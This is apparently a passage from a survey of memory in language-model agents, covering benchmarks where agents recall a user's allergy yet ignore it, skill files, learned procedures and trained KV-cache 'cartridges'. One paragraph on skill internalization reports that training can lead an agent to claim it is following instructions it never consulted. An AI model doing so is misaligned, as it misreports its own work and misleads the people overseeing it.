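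These scores also depend on the model that answers and the instructions it gets. *T-Mem* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 80.26% on LoCoMo with the benchmark's official answering procedure and 93.70% with a competing system's procedure. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), one memory system scored 58.0% on LongMemEval with a small answering model and 65.6% with a stronger one. *TEM* (2026) therefore warns that the published scores it lists do not form a common ranking.

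Nearly all of these questions are direct tests. Qin and colleagues classify all three benchmarks as ones where an explicit query triggers recall. Such questions are easy to score because each has a known answer, and they fit the usual view of memory as the ability to answer questions about the past. Partial exceptions include MemoryAgentBench tasks that ask the agent to classify new items from earlier examples, and ordinary requests in another benchmark, BEAM, that the agent should answer in line with an earlier instruction.

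A direct question also makes the search easy because it specifies what to look for. This may explain why BRIDGE matched the best published systems on LongMemEval and BEAM, within the margin of error, and beat the best memory system on EverMemBench by about six points. Liu and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of this kind cannot be used to distinguish between memory designs, not that BRIDGE is a superior design.

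### InMind and the macaron recipe

In July 2026, Li and colleagues released InMind, a benchmark for cases in which nothing in the request would lead a search to the relevant fact. Each of its 125 tasks has a fact about a user, a direct question about the fact, and an indirect question whose answer should change because of it. For instance, a user who follows halal dietary rules asks about a medicine in capsule form, and capsules may contain animal gelatin. Another user asks about a short trip to Canada that could jeopardise their pending application for US residence.

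To build the tasks, the researchers sampled 3,380 passages from public sources such as drug labels, workplace safety rules and product recalls. Language models turned these into 1,000 candidate tasks. The researchers discarded the 700 in which the fact resembled the indirect question, either in wording or in the embeddings of a small model, MiniLM. They then removed facts that contradicted the rest of the conversation history, and experts checked that each connection was true and that it changed the correct answer. This left 113 tasks, and experts wrote 12 more.

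Each memory system processed a history of 47 chat sessions, with the fact at the end of the ninth. After the remaining 38 sessions, the researchers asked the direct question and, separately, the indirect one. As a control, they gave the answering model, GPT-5-mini, only the indirect question and the short exchange containing the fact. GPT-5-mini also judged whether the fact had reached the context window, without seeing the answer, and whether the answer took the fact into account.

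In one task, the user mentions a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, and almonds are tree nuts, but neither message mentions almonds. When asked directly about the allergy, the system xMemory reported it correctly and added that the user had developed hives after eating trail mix. But its macaron recipe called for 110 grams of almond flour and included no allergy warning. The recipe had a mango filling to suit the user's "mango obsession", so the search apparently found a stored food preference but not the allergy. In the control, the same answering model warned that classic macarons were unsafe for this user and offered a nut-free alternative.

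The table shows results for all 125 tasks, in percent. The search systems use the larger of two embedding models the researchers tried.

| System | Recalls the fact when asked directly | Fact reaches the context window for the indirect question | Uses the fact in the indirect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval of past exchanges | 97.6 | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| A-RAG (the agent plans its own searches) | 93.6 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
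| xMemory (events and facts) | 91.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Mem0 (short facts) | 76.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| A-Mem (notes) | 100.0 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| HippoRAG 2 (graph) | 96.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| MemoryOS (several tiers and a profile) | 96.8 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| Control with the fact in context | – | 100.0 | 84.0 |
| Profile always in view | 98.4 | – | 68.8 |

This pattern is the reverse of implicit memory, since these agents can report a fact that does not affect their behaviour. It also undermines the most natural way to check an assistant's memory, which is to ask it. A user who asks "Do you remember my allergy?" and gets the right answer learns that the record exists, but has little reason to think the assistant will use it when planning a meal.

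### Where the failure occurs

An agent might recommend almond flour because the program never stored the allergy, because the model does not know what macarons contain, or because the search did not find the record. The direct question rules out failed storage in most cases. A-Mem recalled all 125 facts but used only 12 of them when answering indirect questions. Mem0 failed to recall 23% of the facts, so lost or unfindable records could explain part of its result. But if Mem0 had used the facts it recalled at the control's rate of 84%, it would have scored about 65% (0.768 × 84%) instead of 6.4%.

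Missing knowledge cannot explain the gap either, because GPT-5-mini made the connection in 105 of the 125 tasks when it was given the fact. That leaves the search as the explanation, since it returned the decisive fact for the indirect questions in at most 12% of tasks.

A larger embedding model helped only slightly. The fact reached the context window more often in all six memory systems, but the largest improvement, A-Mem's, was from 2.4% to 12.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that an embedding model picks up some knowledge of the world during training, so that its embedding of "grapefruit" is a little closer to those of the drugs it interacts with. This works only when the training text reflects the connection, and it probably reflects many legal, medical or religious connections too weakly.

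Letting the agent search repeatedly did not solve the problem. A-RAG could search up to 15 times per question, yet it used the fact in only 7.2% of tasks. Lilies, for example, are poisonous to cats. Suppose a user who owns a cat asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. A careful agent might search for anything that would make lilies dangerous for this user, but the store records only that the user has a cat, which doesn't resemble that query. The agent would have to think of cats first and then search for a cat, and do the same for toddlers, birds and guests with allergies.

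The judge credited some systems with using the fact more often than the search delivered it. MemoryOS, for example, scored 14.4% although the fact reached the context window in only 7.2% of tasks. A model can mention almonds and ask about allergies without knowing anything about the user, and the judge sometimes gave credit for that. An expert who checked 100 of the judge's verdicts on indirect answers disagreed with 15, all because the judge had been too generous. The true rates of memory use are therefore probably lower than the scores.

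InMind has no run without memory, but HippoRAG 2 with the smaller embedding model comes close, since it delivered the fact in only one of the 125 tasks. When Li and colleagues scored the answers without considering what the model had seen, 24.8% of HippoRAG 2's answers still contained the right warning. The control, which had the fact in view, reached 85.6% on the same scoring. So general caution produces the right warning in about a quarter of answers, and having the fact in view adds roughly 61 percentage points.

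### Keeping a profile in view

If the search is the obstacle, removing it should help. Li and colleagues tested this with a single text file of at most 200 lines, which GPT-5-mini rewrote after every session. The program placed the whole file in front of every question. With *s* for the profile, one formula replaces the earlier two:

*a* = LLM(*q*, *s*)

The model's input now includes both the allergy and the macaron request, so the model can connect them itself. This agent used the fact in 68.8% of the indirect answers, more than four times the rate of the best search system.

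The profile also differs in format and writer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of search. The writer was instructed to keep facts that would change the advice or whose loss would upset or harm the user, a description that closely fits the facts in InMind. A profile written for another purpose might have left many of them out. MemoryOS also shows the model a user profile with every question, but the decisive fact rarely reached that profile. A profile therefore helps only if the program identifies, when writing it, the facts that will matter later.

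*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how users want an assistant to interact with them, includes a similar case study of two situations in which a user had objected to something the assistant did. All four memory stores contained the objection, but the assistant received it only from the store kept as a file.

A model may not use a fact even when the fact is in its context. The profile agent recalled 98.4% of the facts when asked, but used only 68.8% in its indirect answers. If it had used the facts it recalled at the control's rate of 84%, that figure would have been about 83%. The control contained only the fact and the question, whereas the profile contained many other lines that could have drawn the model's attention.

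Liu and colleagues found a clearer case of an agent failing to apply a rule that had been retrieved. In their test, a user remarks in passing that every public endpoint (an address at which a program accepts requests) must limit how often anyone can call it. In a later session, the user asks for a new endpoint for forgotten passwords without mentioning the limit. BRIDGE retrieved the block with the rule in all 20 such scenarios, but the agent applied the rule in only seven. In 12 of the 13 failures, the rule's original wording was in the context window. LangMem, which stores a rule as a separate record, succeeded in 80% of the scenarios.

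The researchers then added a step that collected standing rules from the notes BRIDGE had retrieved and put them in a labelled list at the top. In a new run, this raised the success rate from 52.6% to 94.7%. An extra step that wrote a general summary lowered the rate to 40.0%, so the improvement did not come just from more processing. On a harder version with distracting sessions on related topics, the list raised success from 42.1% to 78.9%, but the general summary also raised it, to 66.7%.

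*We Are What We Remember* (2026), a study of long conversations with fictional characters, also found failures after retrieval. The best memory system was still 20.1 percentage points better at stating facts than at using them in a scene. The relevant memory had failed to reach the model that wrote the reply in only 36 of the system's 100 examined failures.

### The cost of a growing profile

InMind's profile could add 25,000 bytes, or roughly 6,000 tokens of English, to every request. BRIDGE gives the model about as much text per question, so this is a modest amount of text. But a user's history keeps growing and eventually no longer fits in the profile, so the writer has to drop facts without knowing what the user will ask.

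Better search can't recover a fact that an agent's memory no longer holds. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) tested an agent with a limited memory that kept the most recent facts and selected those that best matched the question. All 319 of its failures involved facts that the agent had dropped. Compressing a KV cache can also lose facts. In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that run on a user's own device and compress the cache to save space. When the assistants compressed it before the question arrived, recall of an allergy fell from 97% to 1% or less under every compression method tested.

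A permanent profile also shows the model sensitive facts when they are irrelevant to the request. Li and colleagues give this loss of privacy as a reason not to read their result as a recommendation. The assistant may also bring up personal facts too often, which *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests with requests where using them would be irrelevant, repetitive or awkward. InMind cannot measure this overuse because all its indirect questions require the stored fact, so an assistant that attached allergy warnings to every recipe would not score lower.

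### How far the InMind result carries over

The filter that removed 700 candidates guarantees that similarity search will do badly on the rest. The 16.0% score therefore does not estimate how often assistants overlook relevant facts in everyday use, where many requests resemble the record they need. Nobody has measured how common the difficult cases are. InMind shows that they exist in areas where mistakes can hurt people, and that success on the direct question does not predict success on these cases.

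Li and colleagues used one model, GPT-5-mini, for every answer and every judgment. They name the lack of an independent judge as the most important weakness in their method, although a lenient judge would affect the control as well as the search systems. *MemoProAgent* (2026), which tested unprompted assistance with newer models, found a similar gap. GPT-5.3-Chat succeeded in 96.0% of cases when it received the right memory at the right time, but in 15.3% when standard retrieval chose the memory. For Qwen 3.8 27B, the figures were 77.3% and 7.3%. A stronger model can do more with the right record, but this does not help if the search returns the wrong one. A stronger model might also write better searches, but InMind tested model-written searches only with GPT-5-mini.

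*Locomo-Plus* (2026), another indirect benchmark, gives results that are harder to interpret. It adds situations to LoCoMo in which a later remark should remind the assistant of an earlier one that does not resemble it. Guo and colleagues report that Mem0 scored 15.80%, but that even with the whole conversation in the context window, GPT-4o scored only 21.05% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 26.06%. These two models, which date from 2024 and 2025, did not have to search for the earlier remark, so they must have failed to pick it out or to act on it. InMind's control avoids this difficulty by showing the fact almost alone, so its 84.0% is better read as an upper limit than as what an agent would achieve by reading everything.

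### Reasoning about memories before and during the search

One response is to work out future uses of a fact when storing it. Guo and colleagues built T-Mem, which has a language model write triggers for each record, short descriptions of situations where the record would matter. For a colleague's seafood allergy, a trigger might describe choosing a restaurant for a team dinner. A later question about where to take the team resembles this trigger, so the system retrieves the record of the allergy. T-Mem scored 74.81% on LoCoMo-Plus, compared with 48.63% for the next best system tested. Its score was only 5.45 points lower than its score on LoCoMo. The model still has to foresee the situation when it writes the triggers, and a tree-nut allergy could matter in more situations than anyone would list.

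*JustMem* (2026) instead adapts the search, looking beyond the wording of the original query when evidence is hard to find. It scored 62.59% on LoCoMo-Plus, compared with 15.71% for plain retrieval in the same study.

MemDream, a program by Lu and colleagues, lets a system test its own memory store between conversations. It looks for records that are isolated, repetitive or long unused and pairs each with another record that tends to turn up in the same searches. A model then writes a question that can only be answered with both records. If the search fails to find the evidence, other models diagnose the problem and repair the store, for example by adding a summary that connects the two records. MemDream beat the strongest competing systems by 3.98 points on LoCoMo and 9.1 points on MemoryAgentBench.

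Those gains come mostly from direct questions, so they are weak evidence about cases like the macaron recipe. In a similar case that Lu and colleagues use as their motivating example, the store holds both a nut allergy and the user's baking preferences. MemDream can connect these because both are already stored. It would probably help less with a request about a subject the user had never mentioned.

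In November 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues, including InMind's first author, replaced the similarity search with a model, Jev, that reads every stored exchange. Jev estimates the probability that each exchange contains personal information needed to answer the question, even if that information is only indirectly relevant. Their system, Jetriever, then passes the five exchanges with the highest probabilities to GPT-5-mini. For a user with high blood pressure who asked about cold medicine, Jetriever ranked the diagnosis first out of 241 exchanges, while MiniLM ranked it 54th and BM25 178th.

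Across InMind's 125 tasks, Jetriever ranked the exchange containing the decisive fact first in 84.8% and among the top five in 92.0%. The final answers used the fact in 76.0% of tasks, which was closer to the control's 84.0% than the profile's result was. This supports the original study's diagnosis, because the improvement came from using a model with world knowledge to judge relevance.

Recognising a connection and ranking it highly were different abilities. On 20 of the tasks, Jev and an ordinary language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, both ranked the decisive exchange in the top 50 in 18 cases. Jev ranked it first in 17, but Qwen did so in only 8 because it also gave high scores to many merely plausible exchanges. A much smaller model without broad knowledge ranked it in the top 50 in only 6. These differences are large, though the sample is small.

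This method costs more as the store grows, because every question requires a judgment on every record. Scoring 241 exchanges cost $0.0083 per question, so scoring 100,000 would cost about $3.50 at the same rate. A quick similarity search is the usual way to narrow down the candidates, but it would discard the record of the allergy before Jev could judge it.

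## Skills and habits in agents

Most of the records described so far hold facts about a user. Agents also store know-how, such as the steps for testing a program or the layout a company wants for its reports. In people, skills like H.M.'s star tracing are the standard example of implicit memory. An agent can keep the same kind of knowledge as text, so the content is procedural but the agent accesses it explicitly.

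### Instructions and skill files

The simplest way to give an agent a procedure is to write it in a file that a program copies into the context window at the start of every session. This becomes impractical with hundreds of procedures, because each one takes up space whether or not the task requires it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced a format that avoids this problem. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions in ordinary language, and may also contain scripts, templates and reference material. One example in Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* contains a company's rules for documents and slide decks, along with a script that applies the company's template.

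At first the agent sees only each skill's name and a short description, and it opens the full instructions if the description seems to fit the task. The model chooses by reading the descriptions, so it can use what it knows about the world, unlike the similarity searches that missed the nut allergy. Once a skill is open, the agent can read the procedure back, explain its steps and, if it has permission to edit the file, revise it. People can do the same, and can track changes to the file as they would with any other document.

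Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, measured how much skills help agents on 87 tasks from eight fields. Each task had an automatic check of the result and came with skills that supply general expertise but not the solution. They ran 18 combinations of a model and an agent program (the software that connects the model to files and tools), with and without the skills. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenHands, rose from 51.5% to 67.3%. Natural science tasks gained 28.8 percentage points and mathematics tasks only 9.7, probably because models learn less about specialised laboratory procedures in training than about mathematics.

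Short skills raised the pass rate by 19.0 points and standard-length skills by 21.5, while comprehensive documentation raised it by 0.7. The skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, for instance by prescribing an elaborate procedure where the agent's usual approach worked better. The experiment had no control in which agents received irrelevant text of the same length, so it does not establish which part of a skill produces the gain.

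The agents in SkillsBench usually opened the skills they needed, but *SkillCore* (2026) found that only 3.2% of the agent runs it collected loaded a skill and then acted. Part of the reason for the difference is probably that every SkillsBench task comes with relevant skills. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) criticizes the evidence in general because almost all of it comes from tests in which someone had already picked the right skill.

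Agents don't always write good procedures. In a further experiment, Li, Liu and colleagues had three agents write their own skills before attempting each task. All three scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened what it had written, and sometimes it followed wrong instructions that it had written with confidence. Writing the skills also took effort away from the task.

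### Libraries of code

An agent can also save a procedure as a program. After working out how to extract the tables from a supplier's invoices, for example, it can store the code as a function and call it the next time. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), an influential framework for describing agents, divides their procedural memory into implicit knowledge in the model's weights and explicit knowledge written in the agent's code.

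The agent can read such code, explain it, edit it and test the new version, but it can also run a function knowing only its name and purpose. The function's code then affects the result without entering the context window, so an agent asked how the function works has to open the file or guess. A supervisor who wants a reliable explanation should check that the agent has read the code.

Code has the further advantage that a computer executes it exactly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model gives a correct algorithm for a problem but makes mistakes when it carries out the steps itself, often by losing track of how a variable has changed. Running the algorithm as a program avoids these mistakes.

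### Lessons from past attempts

The agents in SkillsBench wrote their skills before they had tried the task. *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses records of earlier attempts. It turns each record into step-by-step instructions and a more general script, retrieves these for similar tasks, and corrects or drops them as new results come in. On travel planning and simulated household tasks, agents succeeded more often as the collection improved. A collection built with a stronger model also helped a weaker one, which is possible because the know-how is stored as text that any model can read.

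A lesson that an agent has written down may not include the reason for it. An agent that finds the note "always export as CSV" cannot tell whether another format once failed or a user preferred CSV. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) links each lesson to the evidence it came from, so that the agent can check whether the lesson applies to the current task.

Revising memories is also risky. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents often benefit from records of single past episodes but do not reliably turn them into lasting general lessons. Agents that could choose whether to keep, delete or merge their records mostly kept the original episodes and did better than agents that had to merge them.

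Distilling an experience into short facts can also remove patterns that a user demonstrated but never stated. Liu and colleagues compared how memory systems handle these patterns, such as a particular way of laying out an answer, with how they handle stated rules. Systems that extract short facts preserve the rule but lose the pattern, while those that keep whole blocks of conversation preserve the pattern but leave the rule as one remark among many. Classifiers given only the new request could not reliably pick the right kind of memory. They were right 49% to 61% of the time, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 60%.

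### Procedures trained into the weights

Skill files take up context and help only when the agent opens them, so some developers train the procedure into the model. *SKILL0* (2026) shows the model the full text of its skills while it practises, then gradually removes the text until the model can do the tasks without it. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) objects that nobody can inspect a procedure learned this way or change it separately from the rest of the model. The agent may be able to describe what it learned, but experimenters have to test this, and revising the procedure requires more training.

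A common training method can make an agent appear to be reading a skill that is not in its context. Developers record a model solving tasks with a skill in its context, then fine-tune the same model on these transcripts with the skill removed. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) points out that the transcripts still refer to the skill, so the training rewards the model for citing guidance it cannot see. Such an agent may therefore say it is following its instructions without having consulted any.

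A trained procedure can also become hard to trigger. In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026), models learned several skills one after another. Some requests then stopped triggering the right skill, although the models could still perform it when the experimenters reactivated it. A model that fails an ordinary request may therefore still have the skill.

### How ImplicitMemBench works

Agents also pick up procedures during a conversation, without saving them anywhere else. In April 2026 Qin and colleagues released ImplicitMemBench, a set of 300 items that test whether a model, without being reminded, applies something it has just learned. The items are divided equally among procedures, priming and classical conditioning, in which a cue becomes associated with a bad outcome. Each item has a learning phase, an interference phase of other conversation and a test. On the procedure and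 conditioning items, only the model's first attempt counts, even if it then corrects itself.

One procedural item uses an invented operator, Ω, defined by

*a* Ω *b* = 2*a* + *b*²

In the learning phase, the model receives a rule, such as a Ω b = 2a + b², with one to three examples, such as 3 Ω 4 = 6 + 16 = 22. It then goes through 10 to 15 exchanges about related material that follows different rules. In the test, the model must use the operator in a new setting, such as a word problem. If the problem requires 5 Ω 2, the right answer is 10 + 4 = 14. A model that mixes up the two positions would get 4 + 25 = 29. Other procedural items include a copy command that takes the destination before the source and a ban on using the first person.

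The conditioning items include tools that keep failing. In the template example, a user asks the assistant three times to run diagnostics, and each time the tool analyzer_v1 stops with the error "Computational Limit Exceeded". The same tool succeeds when the user asks for a check of the system status, a request that does not contain the word "diagnostics". After two unrelated exchanges, the user asks for diagnostics on the database server. The model passes if it uses a different tool, warns the user, or asks before going ahead, and fails if it just runs analyzer_v1 again.

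The priming items test whether a theme carries over into unrelated work. In one item, the model reads a vivid paragraph about a volcanic eruption or, in the control condition, a dry one about library classification. After a technical exchange about colour printing, it has to suggest three names for a data compression program. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, compares the names from the two conditions and estimates the volcano paragraph's influence on a scale from 0 to 100.

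### Results for 17 models and five people

The table shows six of the 17 models. The first two columns give the percentage of correct first attempts, averaged over three runs, and the overall score is the average of the other three columns.

| Model | Procedures | Conditioning | Priming (influence score) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.3 | 69.7 | 49.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.7 | 67.0 | 49.7 | 64.1 |
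| GPT-5 | 75.3 | 64.0 | 49.7 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.7 | 41.7 | 48.6 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 43.7 | 45.6 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.7 | 35.7 | 44.1 | 43.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall score, 65.3%. Five doctoral students in computer science also completed all 300 items, and Qin and colleagues report that they scored 100% on every part. Five people from one field are too few to show how people in general would do. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025, so the scores are also weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

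The overall score is hard to interpret because it treats priming as accuracy. A volcanic name for a compression program is not a correct answer, and a user may not want one. Models with higher priming scores also broke more of the task's formal requirements (correlation 0.63). The judge's highest scoring band ends at 95, so the students' 100% on priming is almost certainly not on the same scale as the models' scores. With the priming score excluded, DeepSeek-R1's average rises to 73.0%.

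The models succeeded on only 17.6% of the inhibition tasks, where they had to hold back a usual behaviour, compared with 75.0% of the tasks where they had to adopt a preference. For instance, after signs that jargon confused the user, they avoided it in only 4% of cases, but after errors with one directory, they chose the right one 72% of the time. Qin and colleagues conclude that models learn poorly from negative feedback.

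Some of this difference may come from what the models would have done anyway. In one preference item, the assistant gets security warnings whenever it creates a web address beginning with "http", and none with "https". When the user later asks for a website address, most models would probably choose "https" even without the earlier warnings, because it is the normal choice. In the diagnostics example, by contrast, a sensible agent might try the tool again because the earlier failures were on another server and nobody has mentioned an alternative tool. Only the priming items have a control condition without the learning phase. Adding one to the other items would show how much of each score comes from learning.

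### Unprompted use of a visible rule

Qin and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of automatic behaviour that does not depend on deliberate recall, and conclude that current models lack basic mechanisms for implicit memory. But the rule is still in the context window during the test, usually within about 500 tokens. A model can look up the definition of Ω through attention, write it out and calculate the answer. In that case, explicit memory would be improving performance on an indirect test. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model uses available information unprompted, and gives no evidence of a separate kind of storage.

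Two patterns in the results fit this reading. First, the models that scored highest can reason in writing before they answer. One of them, Qwen3 8B, scored 62.4% overall, against 50.8% for the much larger but older Qwen2.5 72B. Writing out a rule is a natural way to use it, although newer models may also be better for other reasons. Second, the amount of interference mattered less than one would expect if the memory were fading. Accuracy on procedures fell from 58.4% with about 200 tokens of interference to 50.1% with 500, but was still 49.5% with 2,000.

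Models also fail to use methods they are able to follow. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents tasks that required organising incoming information, for example as accounts. Agents did better when a hint specified the structure to use, though they still made mistakes. They were evidently able to follow the method but had not come up with it on their own.

Asking the model to state the rule as well would separate these possibilities, but Qin and colleagues did not do this. Experimenters could copy each conversation just before the test and ask in the copy, "How do you calculate *a* Ω *b*?" or "Which requests made the tool fail?" If the model answers correctly but fails the task, it has explicit memory that it does not use. If it fails both, it may never have picked up the rule. Implicit memory would require the model to apply the rule but fail to state it. This seems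 unlikely for a definition that is still in the context window, but more plausible for the conditioning items, where the model has to infer the pattern from examples.

### Adding a memory system to the benchmark

Qin and colleagues also compared three agents that have memory systems to their underlying models. The table gives each model's score first, then the agent's.

| Model and agent | Procedures | Conditioning | Priming | Overall |
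|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEM1 | 50.7 → 27.0 | 35.7 → 63.0 | 44.1 → 34.2 | 43.5 → 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MemAgent | 51.0 → 60.0 | 20.0 → 22.0 | 32.1 → 32.9 | 34.4 → 38.3 |
| Yi 34B, MemGPT | 50.0 → 44.0 | 16.0 → 25.0 | 30.7 → 34.7 | 32.2 → 34.6 |

MemAgent and MemGPT scored slightly higher overall than the plain model, while MEM1 scored about two points lower. On procedures, two of the three did worse than the plain model. The researchers suggest that retrieving memories can interfere with applying a rule immediately. A memory system may also shorten a rule such as the one for Ω, in which every detail matters.

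MEM1 scores lower overall but gains 27 points on conditioning. The overall loss depends on counting priming as a success. Averaged over procedures and conditioning alone, MEM1's score rises slightly, from 43.2% to 45.0%. A summary such as "this tool fails on diagnostics requests" may give an agent what it needs for the conditioning items, even if the same kind of summary damages a precise procedure.

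A further experiment comes closer to testing whether the models had access to the rule. The researchers picked out the key information in each item by hand and stored only that in Mem0, the system that keeps short facts. Qwen2.5 7B's score rose from 35.7% to 76.0% on conditioning and from 50.7% to 62.0% on procedures. DeepSeek-R1's score hardly changed, from 69.7% to 70.0% on conditioning and from 76.3% to 77.0% on procedures.

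Qin and colleagues take these uneven gains as evidence that implicit memory requires more than retrieving the right content. The smaller model's result on conditioning is evidence against this. The model could act on the association once someone had stated it, so much of its original failure must have come from not working the association out or not picking it out of the conversation. DeepSeek-R1's remaining errors need another explanation. It may fail to notice that a rule applies, make mistakes in applying it, or give a reasonable response that the benchmark counts as wrong.

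### Testing recall and use of the same information

In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) ran the control that ImplicitMemBench lacks, though for user preferences instead of procedures. For each of 1,000 preferences, they asked a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and in a separate session set a task that the answer should affect, such as planning a spring picnic. Without the conversation history, the models answered fewer than 3% of the direct questions correctly, so guessing cannot explain their recall. For the indirect test, a judge compared each response with one from the same model without any memory and checked whether it took better account of the preference.

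When users had stated their preferences outright and the whole history was in the context window, GPT-4o recalled 99.0% of the preferences but acted on only 37.9% of those it recalled. The newer Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% and acted on 71.9% of those. Most failures in Li and colleagues' InMind came from search, but these cannot have, because no search took place. In these cases, the models had explicit memory of the preferences but did not use it.

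Preferences that users had only implied were harder to recall than those they had stated. Averaged over both kinds, the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it remembered. Mem0 raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of acting on remembered preferences from 16.3% to 54.6%. Feng and colleagues suggest that Mem0's short statements of fact are easier to act on than the original conversations.

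In 722 cases, the agent with Mem0 recalled a preference but did not act on it. Showing the model the original conversation fixed 30.7% of these cases, which suggests that the search had failed to find it. A plain sentence such as "This user has a pollen allergy" fixed another 53.0%, where the conversation had not been enough. In the remaining 16.2%, the model did not act on even the plain sentence. Most of the failures therefore disappeared when the model was given the right information in a direct form, as with BRIDGE's labelled list of rules.

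## Texts trained into a cache or an adapter

An agent that answers many questions about the same document, such as a company's annual report, normally keeps the whole document in its context window. This takes a lot of memory because the KV cache grows with every token. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) report that Llama 70B needs 84 GB of memory to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens. They train a much smaller cache in advance, so that the model behaves as if it had the document in its context. Other researchers train an adapter for the same purpose.

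Either way, the agent no longer has any text to look up. Whether it can answer questions about the document depends on what the developers trained the cache or adapter to do.

### A cache made of trainable vectors

Eyuboglu and colleagues represent a document with key and value vectors for a fixed number of positions, *p*, which is much smaller than the number of tokens in the document. An ordinary cache holds a key and a value for every token. They call their smaller set of vectors a cartridge. It starts as a copy of the keys and values for the document's first *p* tokens. Each training step compares the model's output with a target, calculates how each number in the cartridge contributed to the error, and adjusts the numbers slightly. The model's own weights stay fixed.

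To use the cartridge, the program loads it in place of the document and adds the user's question. The model then attends to the trained vectors as if they came from *p* tokens of text.

A cartridge's accuracy depends on the values it starts training with. On LongHealth, a set of multiple-choice questions about long fictional patient records, cartridges reached 29.9% when they started from random numbers, 51.3% when they started from the keys and values of an unrelated text, and 55.3% when they started from those of the records themselves.

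### Training on the document itself

The simplest target is the document. The program adjusts the cartridge *Z* so that the model gives each token *c*ᵢ a high probability after the tokens before it, which means minimising

−Σᵢ log *p*(*c*ᵢ | *Z*, *c*₁ … *c*ᵢ₋₁)

Eyuboglu and colleagues tried this on the 2022 annual report of the chip maker AMD. The resulting cartridge let the model reproduce the report almost perfectly while using 107 times less memory than the ordinary cache. But the model did poorly on other requests, such as combining facts from distant sections, calculating the change between two years' figures or summarising a page. It handled these much better with the report in its context. Because the model could not reliably use the text in the cartridge to answer questions, this training did not give it explicit memory of the report.

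### Self-study

The second method, which Eyuboglu and colleagues call self-study, trains the cartridge on conversations about the document. A program gives the model a chunk of the document, usually 512 to 4,096 tokens long, with a general instruction to produce a question, a summary, a structured version of the information, a practical use of it or something creative. The model writes a message that follows the instruction, and a second copy of the model, which is given the chunk but not the instruction, writes the reply. The program repeats this to produce tens of thousands of conversations.

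None of the instructions mentions the document's subject. The instructions for writing questions require the model to include names, dates and other details, so that a reader without the text can tell what the question is about.

The training target also changes. The program runs the model on each conversation in two ways, once with the chunk in its context (the teacher) and once with only the cartridge (the student). It adjusts the cartridge to make the student's predictions match the teacher's, a technique called context distillation. Let *x* be a conversation, *c̃* the chunk it is about, and *v* any token that could come next. The teacher and the student give that token the probabilities

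*P*ᵢ(*v*) = *p*(*v* | *c̃*, *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁)

*Q*ᵢ(*v*) = *p*(*v* | *Z*, *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁)

and the best cartridge is

*Z*\* = arg min over *Z* of Σ₍ₓ, c̃₎ Σᵢ Σᵥ *P*ᵢ(*v*) log(*P*ᵢ(*v*) / *Q*ᵢ(*v*))

The innermost sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero when they agree, and large when the student gives a low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. The other two sums add up this divergence over every position in every conversation.

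### One passage through both methods

Suppose a maintenance manual contains "Drain pump 7 before changing its filter. The filter lasts 90 days." Training on the manual itself teaches a model to complete "The filter lasts" with "90". If a technician asks, "How often does pump 7 need a new filter?", the model may still guess a typical interval or recite another part of the manual, because the question is worded differently and the training never rewarded the model for producing "90" after those words.

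In self-study, the model might write the technician's question itself, with the passage in view, and answer "Every 90 days." Suppose that after "Every" the teacher gives "90" a probability of 95% and the student gives it 5%. If we treat all other tokens as one, the divergence at this position is

0.95 ln(0.95 / 0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 2.65

Training that raises the student's probability to 90% reduces the divergence to about 0.02. Another practice conversation might ask when a filter fitted on 1 March is due for replacement. Practising the answer, 30 May, trains the cartridge to supply the 90-day replacement interval as a premise.

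The model retrieves information when a query from the current text matches a stored key, which may explain why this practice works. Training on the manual fits the keys to queries from the manual's own sentences. Self-study also fits them to queries from questions and half-finished answers, which are the queries the model will produce when someone asks about the manual.

### What self-study achieves and what it costs

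Eyuboglu and colleagues found that, on average across their benchmarks, self-study cartridges matched the performance of the model with the text in its context while using 38.6 times less memory. The reduction was up to 10 times on LongHealth and up to 100 times on questions about research papers. Smaller caches also let a server produce about 26 times as much text per second when many users ask about different documents.

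One benchmark tests whether the model can use what the cartridge contains by having it translate from Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web, using a grammar book. The full book has 484,000 tokens, but Llama 8B's context window holds only 128,000. Because self-study works on one chunk at a time, the researchers could still train a cartridge on the whole book. With this cartridge, the model translated about as well as it did when its context held a version of the book that people had shortened by removing irrelevant parts.

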